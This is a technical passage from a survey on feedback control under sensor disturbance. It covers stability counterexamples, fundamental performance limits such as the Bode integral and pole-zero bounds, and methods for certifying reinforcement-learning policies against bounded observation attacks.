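As on the example plant, a sensor error v acts as an actuator error of size |K(x + v) − K(x)|. If the controller has Lipschitz constant L, this size is at most L·ε, so a loop that is ISS to actuator errors is also ISS to sensor errors. But the recipe above tends to produce controllers that get steeper farther from the origin. In the example, a sensor error of 0.1 changes the action by about 30 at x = 10 and by about 3,000 at x = 100. This is harmless for this plant, because the correct action grows even faster, but the general argument fails without a Lipschitz constant that holds for all x.

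One could still hope that every control-affine plant with a continuous stabilising controller has some other continuous controller that makes it ISS to sensor errors. Freeman disproved this in 1995 with a plant that has two states and one actuator. Its equations look forbidding in the original coordinates. They become simple in the rotated ones that Sanfelice and Teel, in *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise*, use. Let x be a point in the plane at distance r from the target, and let η be the same point turned back about the target by an angle of r² radians. Then

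η̇₁ = −η₁ and η̇₂ = r²·η₂ + u.

The first coordinate decays without control, but the second diverges unless the controller stabilizes it. With accurate measurements, the feedback u = −r²·η₂ − η₂ does this by giving η̇₂ = −η₂. The closed loop is also ISS with respect to actuator errors, since an error d only adds a term to the right-hand side.

The sensors, however, report x, so the controller has to compute η by rotating the reading back through an angle, in radians, equal to the square of the reported distance. At distance 10 that angle is 100 radians, or almost 16 full turns. If the sensors report exactly the right direction but a distance 0.156 too large, the angle becomes 103.14 radians, and the extra 3.14 radians are half a turn. The controller then computes an η₂ of about −10 when the true value is +10, and it pushes outward with full force.

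The error needed for this half turn is √(r² + π) − r, or roughly π/(2r), so it shrinks as the state moves away.

| Distance from target | Reading error that reverses η₂ | State reaches infinity within |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.156 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.0157 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | 0.00157 | 0.0000005 |

The same errors defeat every continuous controller whose action depends only on the current reading. States with η₁ = 0 keep η₁ = 0, so the plant moves along a line, with η₂ as its position. If the controller stabilises the plant with accurate readings, then at every negative position −s it must push upward with a force greater than s³. Otherwise the state would stop there or move further out, and states beyond that point could never get back past it. Now suppose the true state is at a positive position r and the reading shows the negative position in the same direction,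 −√(r² + π). The controller pushes upward, and the plant's drift of r³ is also upward. The state moves out, where a smaller error has the same effect, and it reaches infinity in less than 1/(2r²) units of time.

The better a controller works on the negative side, the harder it drives the plant away on the positive side. With readings accurate to 0.1, the attack works from any distance of 15.7 or more, and with readings accurate to 0.01, from 157 or more. ISS requires a finite bound on the state from every starting point, so it fails for every disturbance bound above zero.

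Freeman's plant is exotic and has two states, but *Input-to-state stability with respect to measurement disturbances for one-dimensional systems* (1999) gives counterexamples with only one. It also shows that in one dimension a controller that varies periodically with time can restore ISS. The difficulty doesn't arise for some large classes of plants. In *Robust Control of Nonlinear Strict-feedback Systems with Measurement Errors*, Liu, Jiang and Hill treat plants built as a chain, in which each state drives the one before it and the action enters at the end. They design the controller one state at a time so that the loop becomes a network of ISS blocks, and then apply a small-gain theorem to it.

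### A controller that ignores the angle

A sensor error of size ε changes the measured distance from the target by at most ε, however far away the state is, and only the angle becomes unreliable. Sanfelice and Teel's controller for Freeman's plant therefore uses only the distance. It is a hybrid controller, which combines continuous motion with discrete switches, and it has a memory.

The size of the action is the cube of the filtered distance reading times a constant of at least 181, which is enough to overpower the drift. The controller picks the sign by guessing, and it stores the distance at its last switch. If the reported distance reaches twice the stored value, the guess was evidently wrong and the controller reverses the sign. If the distance falls to half the stored value, the controller keeps the sign and stores the new distance. A timer enforces a minimum wait between switches,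 and this wait shrinks roughly with the square of the distance, as the escape time does.

A wrong first guess therefore temporarily doubles the distance or increases it somewhat more, and the controller's actions are very large. At distance 2 the drift is at most 8, while the controller's push is about 1,450. In return, Sanfelice and Teel prove a practical form of ISS for the whole class of plants their design covers, including some where the direction in which a positive action pushes is not known in advance. The state ends up within a bound equal to the larger of a small tolerance and a function of the largest sensor error. The designer can make the tolerance as small as desired by tuning one parameter, though the right setting may depend on the starting state. The design needs no prior bound on the sensor error.

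They also simulated the loop from a distance of about 2, with random sensor noise of standard deviation 0.03. The state reached a small region around the target and stayed there while the controller kept switching.

### What continuity gives for free

Freeman's attack works only when the state is already far away, and a weaker guarantee survives. Sanfelice and Teel state in their introduction that if a continuous controller stabilises a plant with continuous dynamics, then for every compact (closed and bounded) set of starting states there is some positive ε such that trajectories from that set stay bounded as long as the sensor error stays below ε.

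The proof uses Kurzweil's theorem that a stable loop of this kind always has a smooth function V that falls along its trajectories. Some level of V is high enough to enclose all the starting states. The region inside that level but outside a small ball around the target is compact, so V falls there at a rate of at least some m > 0. The action, and therefore this rate, varies continuously with the sensor error. For small enough ε the rate is still at least m/2, so the state cannot climb past that level.

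The result covers continuous neural policies, which include networks built from the usual activation functions. A continuous neural policy that stabilises its plant from every start therefore tolerates some sensor error from any bounded set of starts, without special training. But someone still has to show that the policy stabilises the plant, and a high training reward doesn't prove this. The argument also doesn't give the size of the tolerated error, because Kurzweil's theorem proves that V exists without constructing it. On Freeman's plant, for starts up to distance 1,000, the tolerated error is below 0.0016 for every continuous memoryless controller, learned or designed.

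Policies with jumps can lose even this. Sontag's survey describes a state that can move only around a circle, with the target at the bottom. The natural controller moves the state clockwise from the right half and anticlockwise from the left. If the state is just to the left of the top but the sensor reading places it just to the right, the controller moves it clockwise, back towards the top. Arbitrarily small errors can hold the state near the top indefinitely if they always put the reading on the wrong side. The pendulum network described earlier, which has sharp torque boundaries, is vulnerable to similar errors.

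Removing the jump is not always possible. By a theorem of Milnor's, the starting states from which a continuous controller reaches its target must form a region that can be smoothly deformed into flat space. The states of a pendulum that can turn full circle form a cylinder, which cannot be deformed this way, so every continuous memoryless controller fails to bring the pendulum upright from some starting states.

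The usual remedy is to keep going in one direction long enough to clear the boundary before reading the sensor again. Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag's *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input to State Stabilization* proves that this works for every control-affine plant that can be steered to its target from any starting state. The controller, which is generally discontinuous, makes the closed loop ISS to actuator errors, up to a small overshoot, if it samples often enough. Sensor errors must stay below a constant times the shortest interval between samples, so faster sampling reduces the sensor error that the theorem allows.

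## Limits that no controller can beat, designed or learned

No controller can give the example plant an amplification below 1.2, whether it uses a constant k, has memory, or is a neural network trained on millions of episodes. The proof relies only on the fact that two different states can produce the same reading.

Suppose the reactor starts either ε degrees above its target or ε degrees below it. The sensor can read 0 in both cases, an error of exactly ε, so the controller applies the same action u in both. One step later the deviation is either 1.2ε + u or −1.2ε + u. These values are 2.4ε apart, so for any u at least one of them is 1.2ε or more from the target. Random actions do not help, because the average size of the two deviations is at least 1.2ε for every u.

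This limit still applies after the controller has collected many readings. Suppose the two possible starting states are ±ε/1.2¹⁰, or about ±0.16ε. The distance between them grows by 20% per step whatever the controller does, and reaches 2ε at step 10. If the thermometer always reports the midpoint between the two states, its error never exceeds ε up to then, and both histories produce identical readings and identical actions. At step 11 the two states are 2.4ε apart, so at least one of them deviates by 1.2ε or more. The same construction works with any number in place of 10, so no controller can guarantee that the deviation will always be smaller than 1.2ε after some step. The controller with k = 1.2 attains this limit, because its next deviation is always −1.2·v.

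The limit holds for any controller whose actions depend only on the readings so far, whatever the size or training of its network, and even if it has perfect knowledge of the plant. A more accurate sensor would lower the limit by reducing ε, and a plant that drifts more slowly would also lower it. If every reading arrives three steps late, the two states have three more steps to move apart before the controller can react, and the limit rises from 1.2ε to 1.2⁴·ε, or about 2.07ε. In a stable plant the two states move closer together, so the proof gives no lasting limit.

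### The Bode integral

The limit of 1.2 concerns the single most damaging sequence of errors. The classic limit on the response across frequencies comes from Hendrik Bode's 1945 book on feedback amplifiers, and it applies to the sensitivity S. In discrete time, for a stable linear loop in which an action affects the reading one step later at the earliest,

(1/2π)·∫ ln|S| dω = Σ ln|p|.

The integral runs over all frequencies from −π to π. The sum runs over the unstable poles p of PC, the points outside the unit circle where PC is infinite. A pole at 1.2 corresponds to a motion that grows by 20% per step. The average of ln|S| is therefore the same for every stable controller, and an unstable controller increases it by adding its own poles to the sum.

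For the example plant, the average of ln |S| over the unit circle must be ln 1.2, or about 0.182, for every stabilising k. The geometric mean of |S| is therefore 1.2. With k = 1.2, S = (z − 1.2)/z, so |S| on the unit circle is the distance from z to 1.2. That distance is 0.2 for a constant signal and 2.2 for a signal that flips sign at every step.

| k | S, constant signal | S, sign-flipping signal | T, constant signal | T, sign-flipping signal | Geometric mean of S |
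| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.13 | 5 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.47 | 1.4 | 0.47 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.11 | 11 | 1.11 | 10 | 1.2 |

(All entries are sizes, without signs.)

The proof uses the function B(z) = (z − 1.2)/(1.2z − 1), which has magnitude 1 everywhere on the unit circle. Both S and B are zero at z = 1.2, S because P is infinite there. The quotient S/B therefore has no zeros or poles outside the circle, so the average of ln|S/B| over the circle equals its value at infinity. At infinity, S is 1 because an action cannot affect the current reading, and B is 1/1.2, so the average is ln 1.2. This is also the average of ln|S|, because |B| = 1 on the circle.

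A designer can choose where S is small, but S must then be larger at other frequencies, which engineers call the waterbed effect. Suppose the reactor should follow its target to within 10% over the lowest quarter of the frequency range, so that |S| is at most 0.1 there. Then ln|S| averages at least 1.01 over the other three quarters, and |S| must reach at least 2.75 somewhere. If the same accuracy has to extend over half the range, |S| must reach at least 14.4. Since S and T add up to 1, |T| is then at least 13.4 at that frequency, and the loop magnifies sensor errors there more than thirteenfold.

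In continuous time the formula is

∫ ln|S| dω = π·Σ Re(p),

where ω runs from 0 to infinity and the sum is over the poles p with positive real part. It requires PC to fall at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. A reactor that grows at 0.2·x per minute under u = −x does not meet this condition, and its S is below 1 at every frequency. But a real thermometer and a real heater each take time to respond. With their lags in the model PC does fall fast enough, and the formula applies. In principle a designer could still spread the cost thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, but the hardware responds over only a limited range.

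### Unstable poles and zeros

A lower bound on the H-infinity norm of T matters more directly for sensor disturbance. The bound depends on the plant's unstable poles and on its unstable zeros, the points q outside the unit circle where P is zero. If a plant with such a zero starts in the right state and its input grows like qᵗ, its output stays at zero. A sensor on the output therefore does not detect the motion growing inside the plant.

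Xu and colleagues take the bound from the textbook by Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum and prove it in discrete time. With one unstable pole p and one unstable zero q, every stabilising linear controller has

‖T‖∞ ≥ |(pq − 1)/(p − q)|.

At the pole p, S is 0, so T is 1. At the zero q, T is 0. Dividing T by (z − q)/(1 − qz), which has size 1 on the unit circle, removes the zero without changing the size of T on the circle. The quotient has size |(pq − 1)/(p − q)| at the pole. Because the quotient has no poles outside the circle, its size there cannot exceed its maximum on the circle, so T must be at least this large at some frequency.

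The bound grows without limit as the zero approaches the pole, and tends to p as the zero moves to infinity. A one-step delay has the same effect as a zero at infinity, so the bound for the example plant is 1.2. This value matches the one from the indistinguishability argument, although one bound concerns energy and the other the peak.

### Which limits survive nonlinear controllers

The proofs in the last two parts use transfer functions, which neural policies do not have, but the bound on T still applies to these policies in another form. Khargonekar and Poolla (1986), in *Uniformly optimal control of linear time-invariant plants*, showed that if the plant is linear and does not change over time, nonlinear controllers cannot make the closed loop's gain from outside signals smaller than linear ones can. So on such a plant, the pole-zero bound is also a lower bound on a neural policy's worst-case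 energy gain from sensor disturbance to output.

The same paper notes that the result fails for robust control, where the plant itself is uncertain. Khargonekar, Poolla and Tannenbaum (1985), in *Robust Control of Linear Time-Invariant Plants Using Periodic Compensation*, had already given an example with P = (z − 2)/(z − 3). Suppose the sensor reports m times the true output, where m is constant but unknown. A linear controller that does not change over time can stabilise the loop for all m in a range only if the top of the range is less than 2.25 times the bottom. Their controller instead applies −18 times the current reading at odd steps and −108 times the previous reading at even steps. Every two steps, this multiplies the plant's state by 9/(1 + 18m), which is 0.9 for m = 0.5 and about 0.1 for m = 5, so the loop is stable over a tenfold range of m.

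This controller handles errors in the sensor's scale well but errors in its offset badly. With m = 1, a constant sensor error of one unit moves the true output by 52 units at every even step. The pole-zero bound for this plant is 5, and an alternating controller cannot beat it. Khargonekar and colleagues also proved that time-varying control cannot lower the smallest achievable size of a weighted S, so varying the controller over time helps only with some kinds of plant uncertainty.

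Schmid, in *Limitations of nonlinear periodic sampled-data control for robust stabilization*, lists several further results of this kind and gives a construction that makes them plausible. A periodic controller can be started at any point of its cycle, and each starting point gives a closed loop with the same worst-case gain. These loops can be averaged by averaging a free parameter in which the closed loop is linear, and the result is a loop with a stabilising controller that does not change over time. The gain of an average is at most the average of the gains, so the new controller is at least as good. The argument covers plant errors of any form up to a given size, but not a single unknown scale factor like m, which is the case where the alternating controller has its advantage.

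Bode's integral does not apply to a nonlinear loop, which has no sensitivity function S to integrate. Martins and Dahleh (2008), in *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels*, replaced it with a law about differential entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random signal is. The law is that feedback using only past and present signals cannot reduce the entropy that outside disturbances put into the loop. Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, use this approach to derive limits on signal size. The controllers may be nonlinear, time-varying, random or learned, but they must stabilise a linear plant.

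Fang and Zhu's proof considers a random disturbance d added to the controller's action. The controller acts before d arrives, so it cannot cancel the unpredictable part of d, and the plant's input has at least the entropy of that part. In the example plant, the effect of the unknown starting state also grows by 20% per step, and a controller can only counter it by acting on information about that state. This information adds at least log₂ 1.2, or 0.26 bits, per step to the input's entropy. A signal with a given entropy has a minimum size, which gives a lower bound on the size of the input.

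If d is independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the total input to the reactor has a standard deviation of at least 1.2 degrees. The linear controller with k = 0.367 attains this bound because its S has size 1.2 at every frequency. If d is uniform between −1 and 1 degree, the total input must reach at least 1.2 degrees in size.

*Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) extends the entropy version of Bode's formula to nonlinear plants. In *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007) found that giving the controller a preview of the disturbance over a finite-capacity channel loosens Bode's limit only by a constant. All these results require some randomness in the disturbance. If a thermometer always reads one degree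 high, its error is perfectly predictable after the first reading, so the entropy bounds give no limit, but the indistinguishability argument still applies.

Nonlinear plants also have a rougher counterpart to the rule that S and T add up to 1. In *A sensitivity trade-off arising in small-gain design for nonlinear systems*, Chaillet and Ito study two blocks in a loop, each with a property weaker than ISS. They assume that a designer can tune the first block to reject its own disturbances as strongly as desired. For a broad class of second blocks, this tuning cannot remove the effect of disturbances that enter the second block. For any distance from the target, some bounded disturbance eventually keeps the state at least that far away, whatever the tuning.

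### A pole seen through one point

Xu and colleagues tested whether these limits show up in learned controllers. In their cart simulation, they varied how much of the one-metre pole a camera could see. The controller received only the highest visible point's position along the track, 50 times a second. If that point is below the top of the pole, the pole can rotate about it and fall while the cart slides the other way, without changing the readings. This hidden motion gives the plant an unstable zero.

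The hidden motion grows at a rate of 9.9 per second when the visible point is at 0.9 metres, and at 5.7 per second when it is at 0.7 metres. The fall of an uncontrolled pole grows at 3.3 per second. Lowering the visible point therefore moves the transfer function's zero towards its pole. With the study's masses and time step, the pole-zero bound on T is 2.09 at 0.9 metres, 2.89 at 0.8 and 3.85 at 0.7. When the top is visible, there is no unstable zero and the bound is 1.

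The study compared its H-infinity controller, designed from a fitted linear model, with a neural policy trained for up to 10,000 episodes with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy received the last 200 position estimates as input. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, or ten seconds, and the reward was the number of steps before the pole tilted by more than 15 degrees or the cart left a 1.2-metre stretch of track. The position came from the simulator, a depth camera or a colour camera. For the cameras, a separate neural network estimated the position from the image, with a typical error of 0.03% of the position's range for depth images and 0.25% for colour images.

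The table gives average rewards over 100 episodes, with the learned policy before the H-infinity controller in each pair.

| Height of visible point | Lower bound on T | Exact position | Depth camera | Colour camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 m | 1 | 500 / 380 | 500 / 396 | 420 / 361 |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 500 / 296 | 500 / 241 | 252 / 229 |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 500 / 127 | 471 / 90 | 125 / 24 |
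| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 89 / 14 | 93 / 4 | 81 / 6 |

The learned policy earned a higher average reward than the H-infinity controller in every setting. It usually completed more episodes too, but with the colour camera and the visible point at 0.9 metres, it completed 1% while the H-infinity controller completed 31%. At 0.7 metres neither controller completed any episodes, even with exact readings. Poorer sensors reduced performance more when the visible point was lower, as the bound on T would suggest. Replacing exact readings with the colour camera reduced the learned policy's reward by 16% at 1.0 metres and by 75% at 0.8 metres.

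The H-infinity controller did worse mainly because its model was linear. It held the pole perfectly after small initial deviations but failed almost at once after larger ones. So at 0.9 metres with the depth camera, at least half its episodes ended within about three steps. It needed far less data, reaching its best performance with a few hundred data points. Xu and colleagues suggest that a slightly richer model, such as a piecewise linear one, could close the performance gap.

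The bound concerns only how strongly the loop amplifies sensor errors, so it cannot alone explain the failures at 0.7 metres with exact readings. But the same fraction is also a lower bound on S, and a loop with a large S is sensitive to modelling errors and other disturbances. The researchers suspect that learning is also harder, because only near-optimal policies survive long enough to earn informative rewards. A bound of 3.9 doesn't make balancing impossible, and a policy with more training might have managed it. The study used one simulated task and the algorithms of 2021. It measured average reward under ordinary sensor errors and did not test the worst case.

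### How much data learning needs

Bruce Lee and Nikolai Matni, two of the cartpole researchers, later worked on a theory of why such tasks are hard to learn. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn the LQG controller for a linear plant with an unknown parameter. An algorithm designs a controller from recordings of N runs of the plant. The paper analyzes the excess cost, which is this controller's average cost minus that of the best controller for the true plant.

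An algorithm could be lucky and always return the best controller for one particular plant. Lee and colleagues therefore take the worst expected excess cost over all plants close to a given one. Once N is large enough, every algorithm has

excess cost ≥ (1/4)·Tr(H·F⁻¹)/N,

where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix H measures how quickly the cost rises when a controller is designed for a slightly wrong parameter. F is the Fisher information, which measures how much one run reveals about the parameter. A simple method, which estimates the parameter and then designs the controller as if the estimate were exact, has an excess cost of (1/2)·Tr(H·F⁻¹)/N in the limit of much data. So no algorithm can improve on it by more than a factor of two in that limit.

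The bound can be large in several examples. One is a discrete-time relative of Doyle's fragile LQG loop, with two states that each double at every step. A number σ sets both the variance of the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. As σ shrinks, the best achievable cost approaches a constant, but the excess cost grows like 1/(N·σ^1.5), where N is the amount of data. If σ is 100 times smaller, learning takes about 1,000 times as much data. Better sensors make this problem harder to learn because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive and its loop comes close to instability. Designing for more noise than is present restores robustness but permanently worsens average performance somewhat.

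In an example closer to the cartpole, the plant has two poles at 1 and an unstable zero at 1 + ξ. As ξ shrinks, the best cost grows like 1/ξ³ and the lower bound on the excess cost like 1/(N·ξ⁴). Halving the distance between the zero and the poles therefore doubles the data needed to get within, say, 10% of the best cost. In another case, a sensor parameter s has little effect on the best cost when s is large. But as s grows, the cost becomes more sensitive to the unknown parameter and the recordings contain less information about that parameter, so ten times the s requires about 1,000 times the data. Adding random probing signals to the recorded runs lowers the requirement but does not change how it grows.

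More data does not help if the model has the wrong form. In a variant of the first example, the designer assumes an actuator strength that is wrong by a fraction δ and fits only the other parameter. The excess cost then stays near δ²·H no matter how many runs there are, and H grows without limit as σ shrinks.

The theorem covers any learning algorithm that returns a linear controller that stays fixed after training. This restriction does not hurt performance when the plant is known, because the best LQG controller is linear. For an unknown plant, it excludes neural policies and controllers that keep learning while they run. The bound does not apply when there is little data, and a fixed robust controller that ignores the recordings can then be the better choice. The cost is an average over random noise, so the theorem does not bound the harm from the worst sensor disturbance. No equivalent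 theorem for neural policies or for worst-case cost seems to have appeared by late 2026.

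## Certificates for reinforcement-learning policies under bounded sensor disturbance

The limits in the previous section apply to every controller, whereas a certificate bounds the harm that sensor disturbance can do to one trained policy. Proving such a bound requires a precise definition of what the disturbance may do. Most later work uses the state-adversarial decision process, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*.

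### The state-adversarial decision process

An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues add an opponent and, for each state s, a set B(s) of readings that the opponent may show the policy in place of s. Usually B(s) contains every reading within ε of s in the ℓ∞ norm. The policy picks its action from the reading, but the plant's next state depends on that action and the true state.

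For a fixed policy π, let V(s) be the discounted total reward from state s against the worst opponent. It satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a|ŝ)·Σ p(s′|s,a)·[R(s,a,s′) + ρ·V(s′)],

where the sums run over actions a and next states s′. The opponent thus faces an ordinary decision process, in which its actions are the readings it shows and its reward is the policy's loss. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any first guess converges to V. For a small plant with a known model, a computer can therefore find the exact worst case.

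Finding the best policy is harder, as a three-state example from the same paper shows. In each state the policy can stay or move on to the next state, and state 3 leads back to state 1. The reward is 1 for moving on from state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. With ρ = 0.99 and no disturbance, the best policy moves on from state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3, which earns 100. If the opponent can show the policy any state, it can show state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The policy then always takes the wrong action and earns 0. A policy that flips a coin in every state earns 50 on average, whatever the opponent shows.

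No policy in this example is best from every starting state. Earning the full 100 from states 2 and 3 requires always staying there. Any chance of moving on in state 1 would let the opponent trigger the same move in states 2 and 3, so the policy must also always stay in state 1, where it earns 0 and the coin-flipper earns 50. (The proof covers policies without memory.)

Zhang and colleagues also show that the worst opponent can cause a loss of at most 2·[1 + ρ/(1 − ρ)²]·R·D. Here R is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a state and at a permitted false reading of it. Total variation distance is the most that the probability of any set of actions can change. For ρ = 0.99, the factor multiplying R·D is about 19,800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative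 only when D is below 0.005. It has mainly been used to justify a training penalty on D.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that conflicts like the one in the three-state example are rare. They consider finite sets of actions and allow only false readings for which the best action is the same as in the true state. Under these assumptions, an optimal robust policy always exists and is the same as the ordinary optimal policy, so robustness need not reduce undisturbed performance. They attribute the fragility of trained networks to the training objective, which reduces the average error of the learned values, while robustness requires a small maximum error. Their algorithms minimise an approximation of that maximum.

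They argue that the excluded states make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks. But a plant that a controller holds at a target could still spend most of its time in those states. For example, if the reactor's heater could only be on or off, the best action would switch near the target temperature, which is where a good controller keeps the reactor.

The theory doesn't give a number for a large network on a plant with an unknown model. Researchers have three main ways to compute one.

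| Method | What it bounds | Sensor errors covered | Horizon | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bound propagation | One action, or its estimated value | Limit on each reading, usually ℓ∞ | One decision | Certain, for the given network |
| Smoothing | One action, or the reward of an episode | ℓ2 limit on each reading, or on the episode as a whole | One decision or one episode | Statistical, often 99% |
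| Abstract interpretation with a learned model | Reward over several steps | ℓ∞ limit on each reading | Tens of steps at most on the harder benchmarks | Statistical, and weaker as the horizon grows |

### Pushing a box of readings through the network

Many policies with a finite set of actions use a Q-network to estimate the future reward from each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) adds a defence called CARRL to a trained Q-network. At every step, CARRL constructs a box, centred on the sensor reading, that must contain the true state. It computes a lower bound on each action's estimate over the whole box and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

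Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads 1 degree above target and ε is 0.5, so the true deviation s is between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose also that the network assigns gentle cooling a value of 0.7 whatever the reading, and hard cooling a value of h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = max(s, 0) and h₂ = max(s − 1, 0). Units of this form, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, are standard in such networks. The simplest method calculates the range of each quantity from the end points of its inputs' ranges. This gives h₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so the estimated value of hard cooling is between 0 and 1.5. The true range is 0.5 to 1. The estimate is too wide because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single temperature produces both.

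CARRL uses tighter bounds. The input to h₂ may be positive or negative, so CARRL encloses h₂ between two sloping lines, 0.5·(s − 1) and 0.5·(s − 0.5), and keeps both as functions of s. The value of hard cooling is then at least s − 0.5·(s − 0.5), which is never below 0.5 in the box, and at most 0.5·s + 0.5, which is never above 1.25. The ordinary policy would cool hard, since it values hard cooling at 1 and gentle cooling at 0.7. CARRL cools gently because the lower bound for hard cooling, 0.5, is less than 0.7. It also certifies that gentle cooling is at most 1.25 − 0.7 = 0.55 worse than the best action for the true temperature.

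The certificate holds for any ℓp norm and allows a separate disturbance limit for each sensor. It is expressed in the network's value estimates, and the guarantee assumes that training has made those estimates correct. If the network greatly overestimates the value of gentle cooling, the certificate does too. The certificate is fast to compute. The method that CARRL extends can check an image classifier on one picture in under 0.2 seconds. Computing the exact range is NP-complete, which makes it too slow for large networks in real time.

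Zhang and colleagues used related bounds during training to keep the highest-valued action the same for every permitted reading. They then ran 50 episodes of each Atari game and counted the actions that no attack could change if it shifted each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255.

| Game | Reward, undisturbed | Reward, attacked | Actions certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
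| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| Road Runner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

An ordinary network also scored 21 in undisturbed Pong but fell to −21, the lowest possible score, under attack. The researchers could certify none of its actions. Another network, trained against simulated attacks instead of bounds, still scored 21 under attack, but the researchers couldn't certify any of its actions either. So a missing certificate doesn't mean a policy is vulnerable. In Freeway, the certified network scored 30 and the ordinary network scored 34.

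In Pong, the disturbance could not change any action, so the score was certified too. This reasoning fails if even one action is uncertified, and Zhang and colleagues judged that certifying the reward is impossible for most tasks.

### Smoothing the policy with noise

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the reward without examining the network or modelling the plant. The policy adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the network receives it, so a sensor error only shifts the centre of the noise. If the shift is small compared with σ, the noise distributions with and without the error overlap heavily, so an outcome that was common without the error cannot become rare.

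The opponent has a budget B for the ℓ2 norm of all its errors in the episode together. It can choose each error after observing everything that has happened so far, including the noise. The theorem is that an outcome with probability at least p without an opponent still has probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

with one, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a smoothed policy balances a pole for a whole episode in 90% of runs. The guaranteed share is 78% for B = 0.5σ, 61% for B = σ and 24% for B = 2σ.

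The proof for image classifiers assumes that the attacker fixes the error before the noise is drawn. In an episode, later errors can depend on earlier noise, and the sum of noise and error is then no longer Gaussian, so that proof does not carry over directly. Kumar and colleagues prove that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. They then prove that no attacker can lower the probability further than one that uses its whole budget on one sensor at the first step, against the plant and policy most vulnerable to this. They also construct such a plant and policy, so the formula cannot be improved without further information. Like the small-gain theorem, the formula is exact for the worst case in a large class but may be very conservative for a particular plant.

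In tests on Pong and cart-pole, the certified average reward of the smoothed policies was higher than the reward that undefended policies earned under an actual attack.

To turn the formula into a bound on average reward, a computer runs many noisy episodes and sorts their rewards to estimate the probability of reaching each level. It lowers each estimate to allow for sampling error, by 1.6 percentage points for 10,000 episodes at 99% confidence, and then applies the formula. If 90% of those episodes earned 200 and the rest earned 100, the average is 190, and the certified average for B = σ is about 145.

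CROP, a 2022 framework, uses smoothing to certify individual actions of Q-networks. It averages each action's value over the noise, and these averages cannot change abruptly as the sensor reading changes. If values range from 0 to 1, the best action averages 0.8, the runner-up averages 0.5, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.2, then no sensor error with an ℓ2 norm below 0.084 can change the chosen action.

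The noise reduces performance even without an attack. In the example plant with k = 0.7, it makes the temperature fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.81σ. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut the undisturbed success rate to about 65% for every policy compared. The researchers therefore deployed the policy without the noise, so the certificate does not cover the deployed policy and served only to check how smooth it was.

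### Newer smoothing methods

Certificates are larger if the policy is trained for them. Earlier methods trained on noisy readings to try to enlarge the certificates. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the Q-network to widen the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. A sensor error has to close this gap before it can change the action. Adding this goal directly to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate its values, so CAMP trains a second network with ordinary Q-learning. The first network learns to imitate the second network's choices while widening its own gap.

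The certificate comes from Kumar and colleagues. It applies to disturbances within an ℓ2 budget for the whole episode, and each bound is computed from 10,000 noisy episodes. In a cart-pole task where the policy received the last five readings, with σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified average reward for budgets from 0.2 to 1.0. The gains in Atari games were smaller. Training with CAMP took about twice as long in most tasks, for example 27.9 GPU-hours instead of 12.7 in Pong. CAMP works only for finite sets of actions.

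Wang and colleagues also recorded the smallest gap for each cart-pole policy over 10,000 episodes. It was zero for the older methods and at most 0.0002 for CAMP, so even a policy trained to widen the gap passes through states where a tiny error can change the action. A certificate for the whole episode can still hold despite such states.

Under actual attacks, the policies earned more than their certified minimum. This may be partly because one of the attacks used its budget from the first step onwards instead of saving it for the most damaging moments. The true worst case lies between the certified minimum and the reward earned under attack.

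Li and colleagues' 2026 work on risk-averse certificates builds on ReCePS, a 2024 framework that also handles budgets in norms other than ℓ2. ReCePS bounds how much an opponent can change the probability distribution over whole episodes, then uses convex optimisation to find the lowest average reward possible within that bound. For an ℓ1 budget, where the sizes of all the errors add up to at most B, Li and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the original and disturbed distributions by 2·Φ(B/2σ) − 1. With B = σ this is 0.38, so an outcome with probability 90% without disturbance still has a probability of at least 52% with it. The formula from Kumar and colleagues gives 61% for the same errors, because their ℓ2 norm is also at most B. ReCePS is thus more general but can give looser guarantees.

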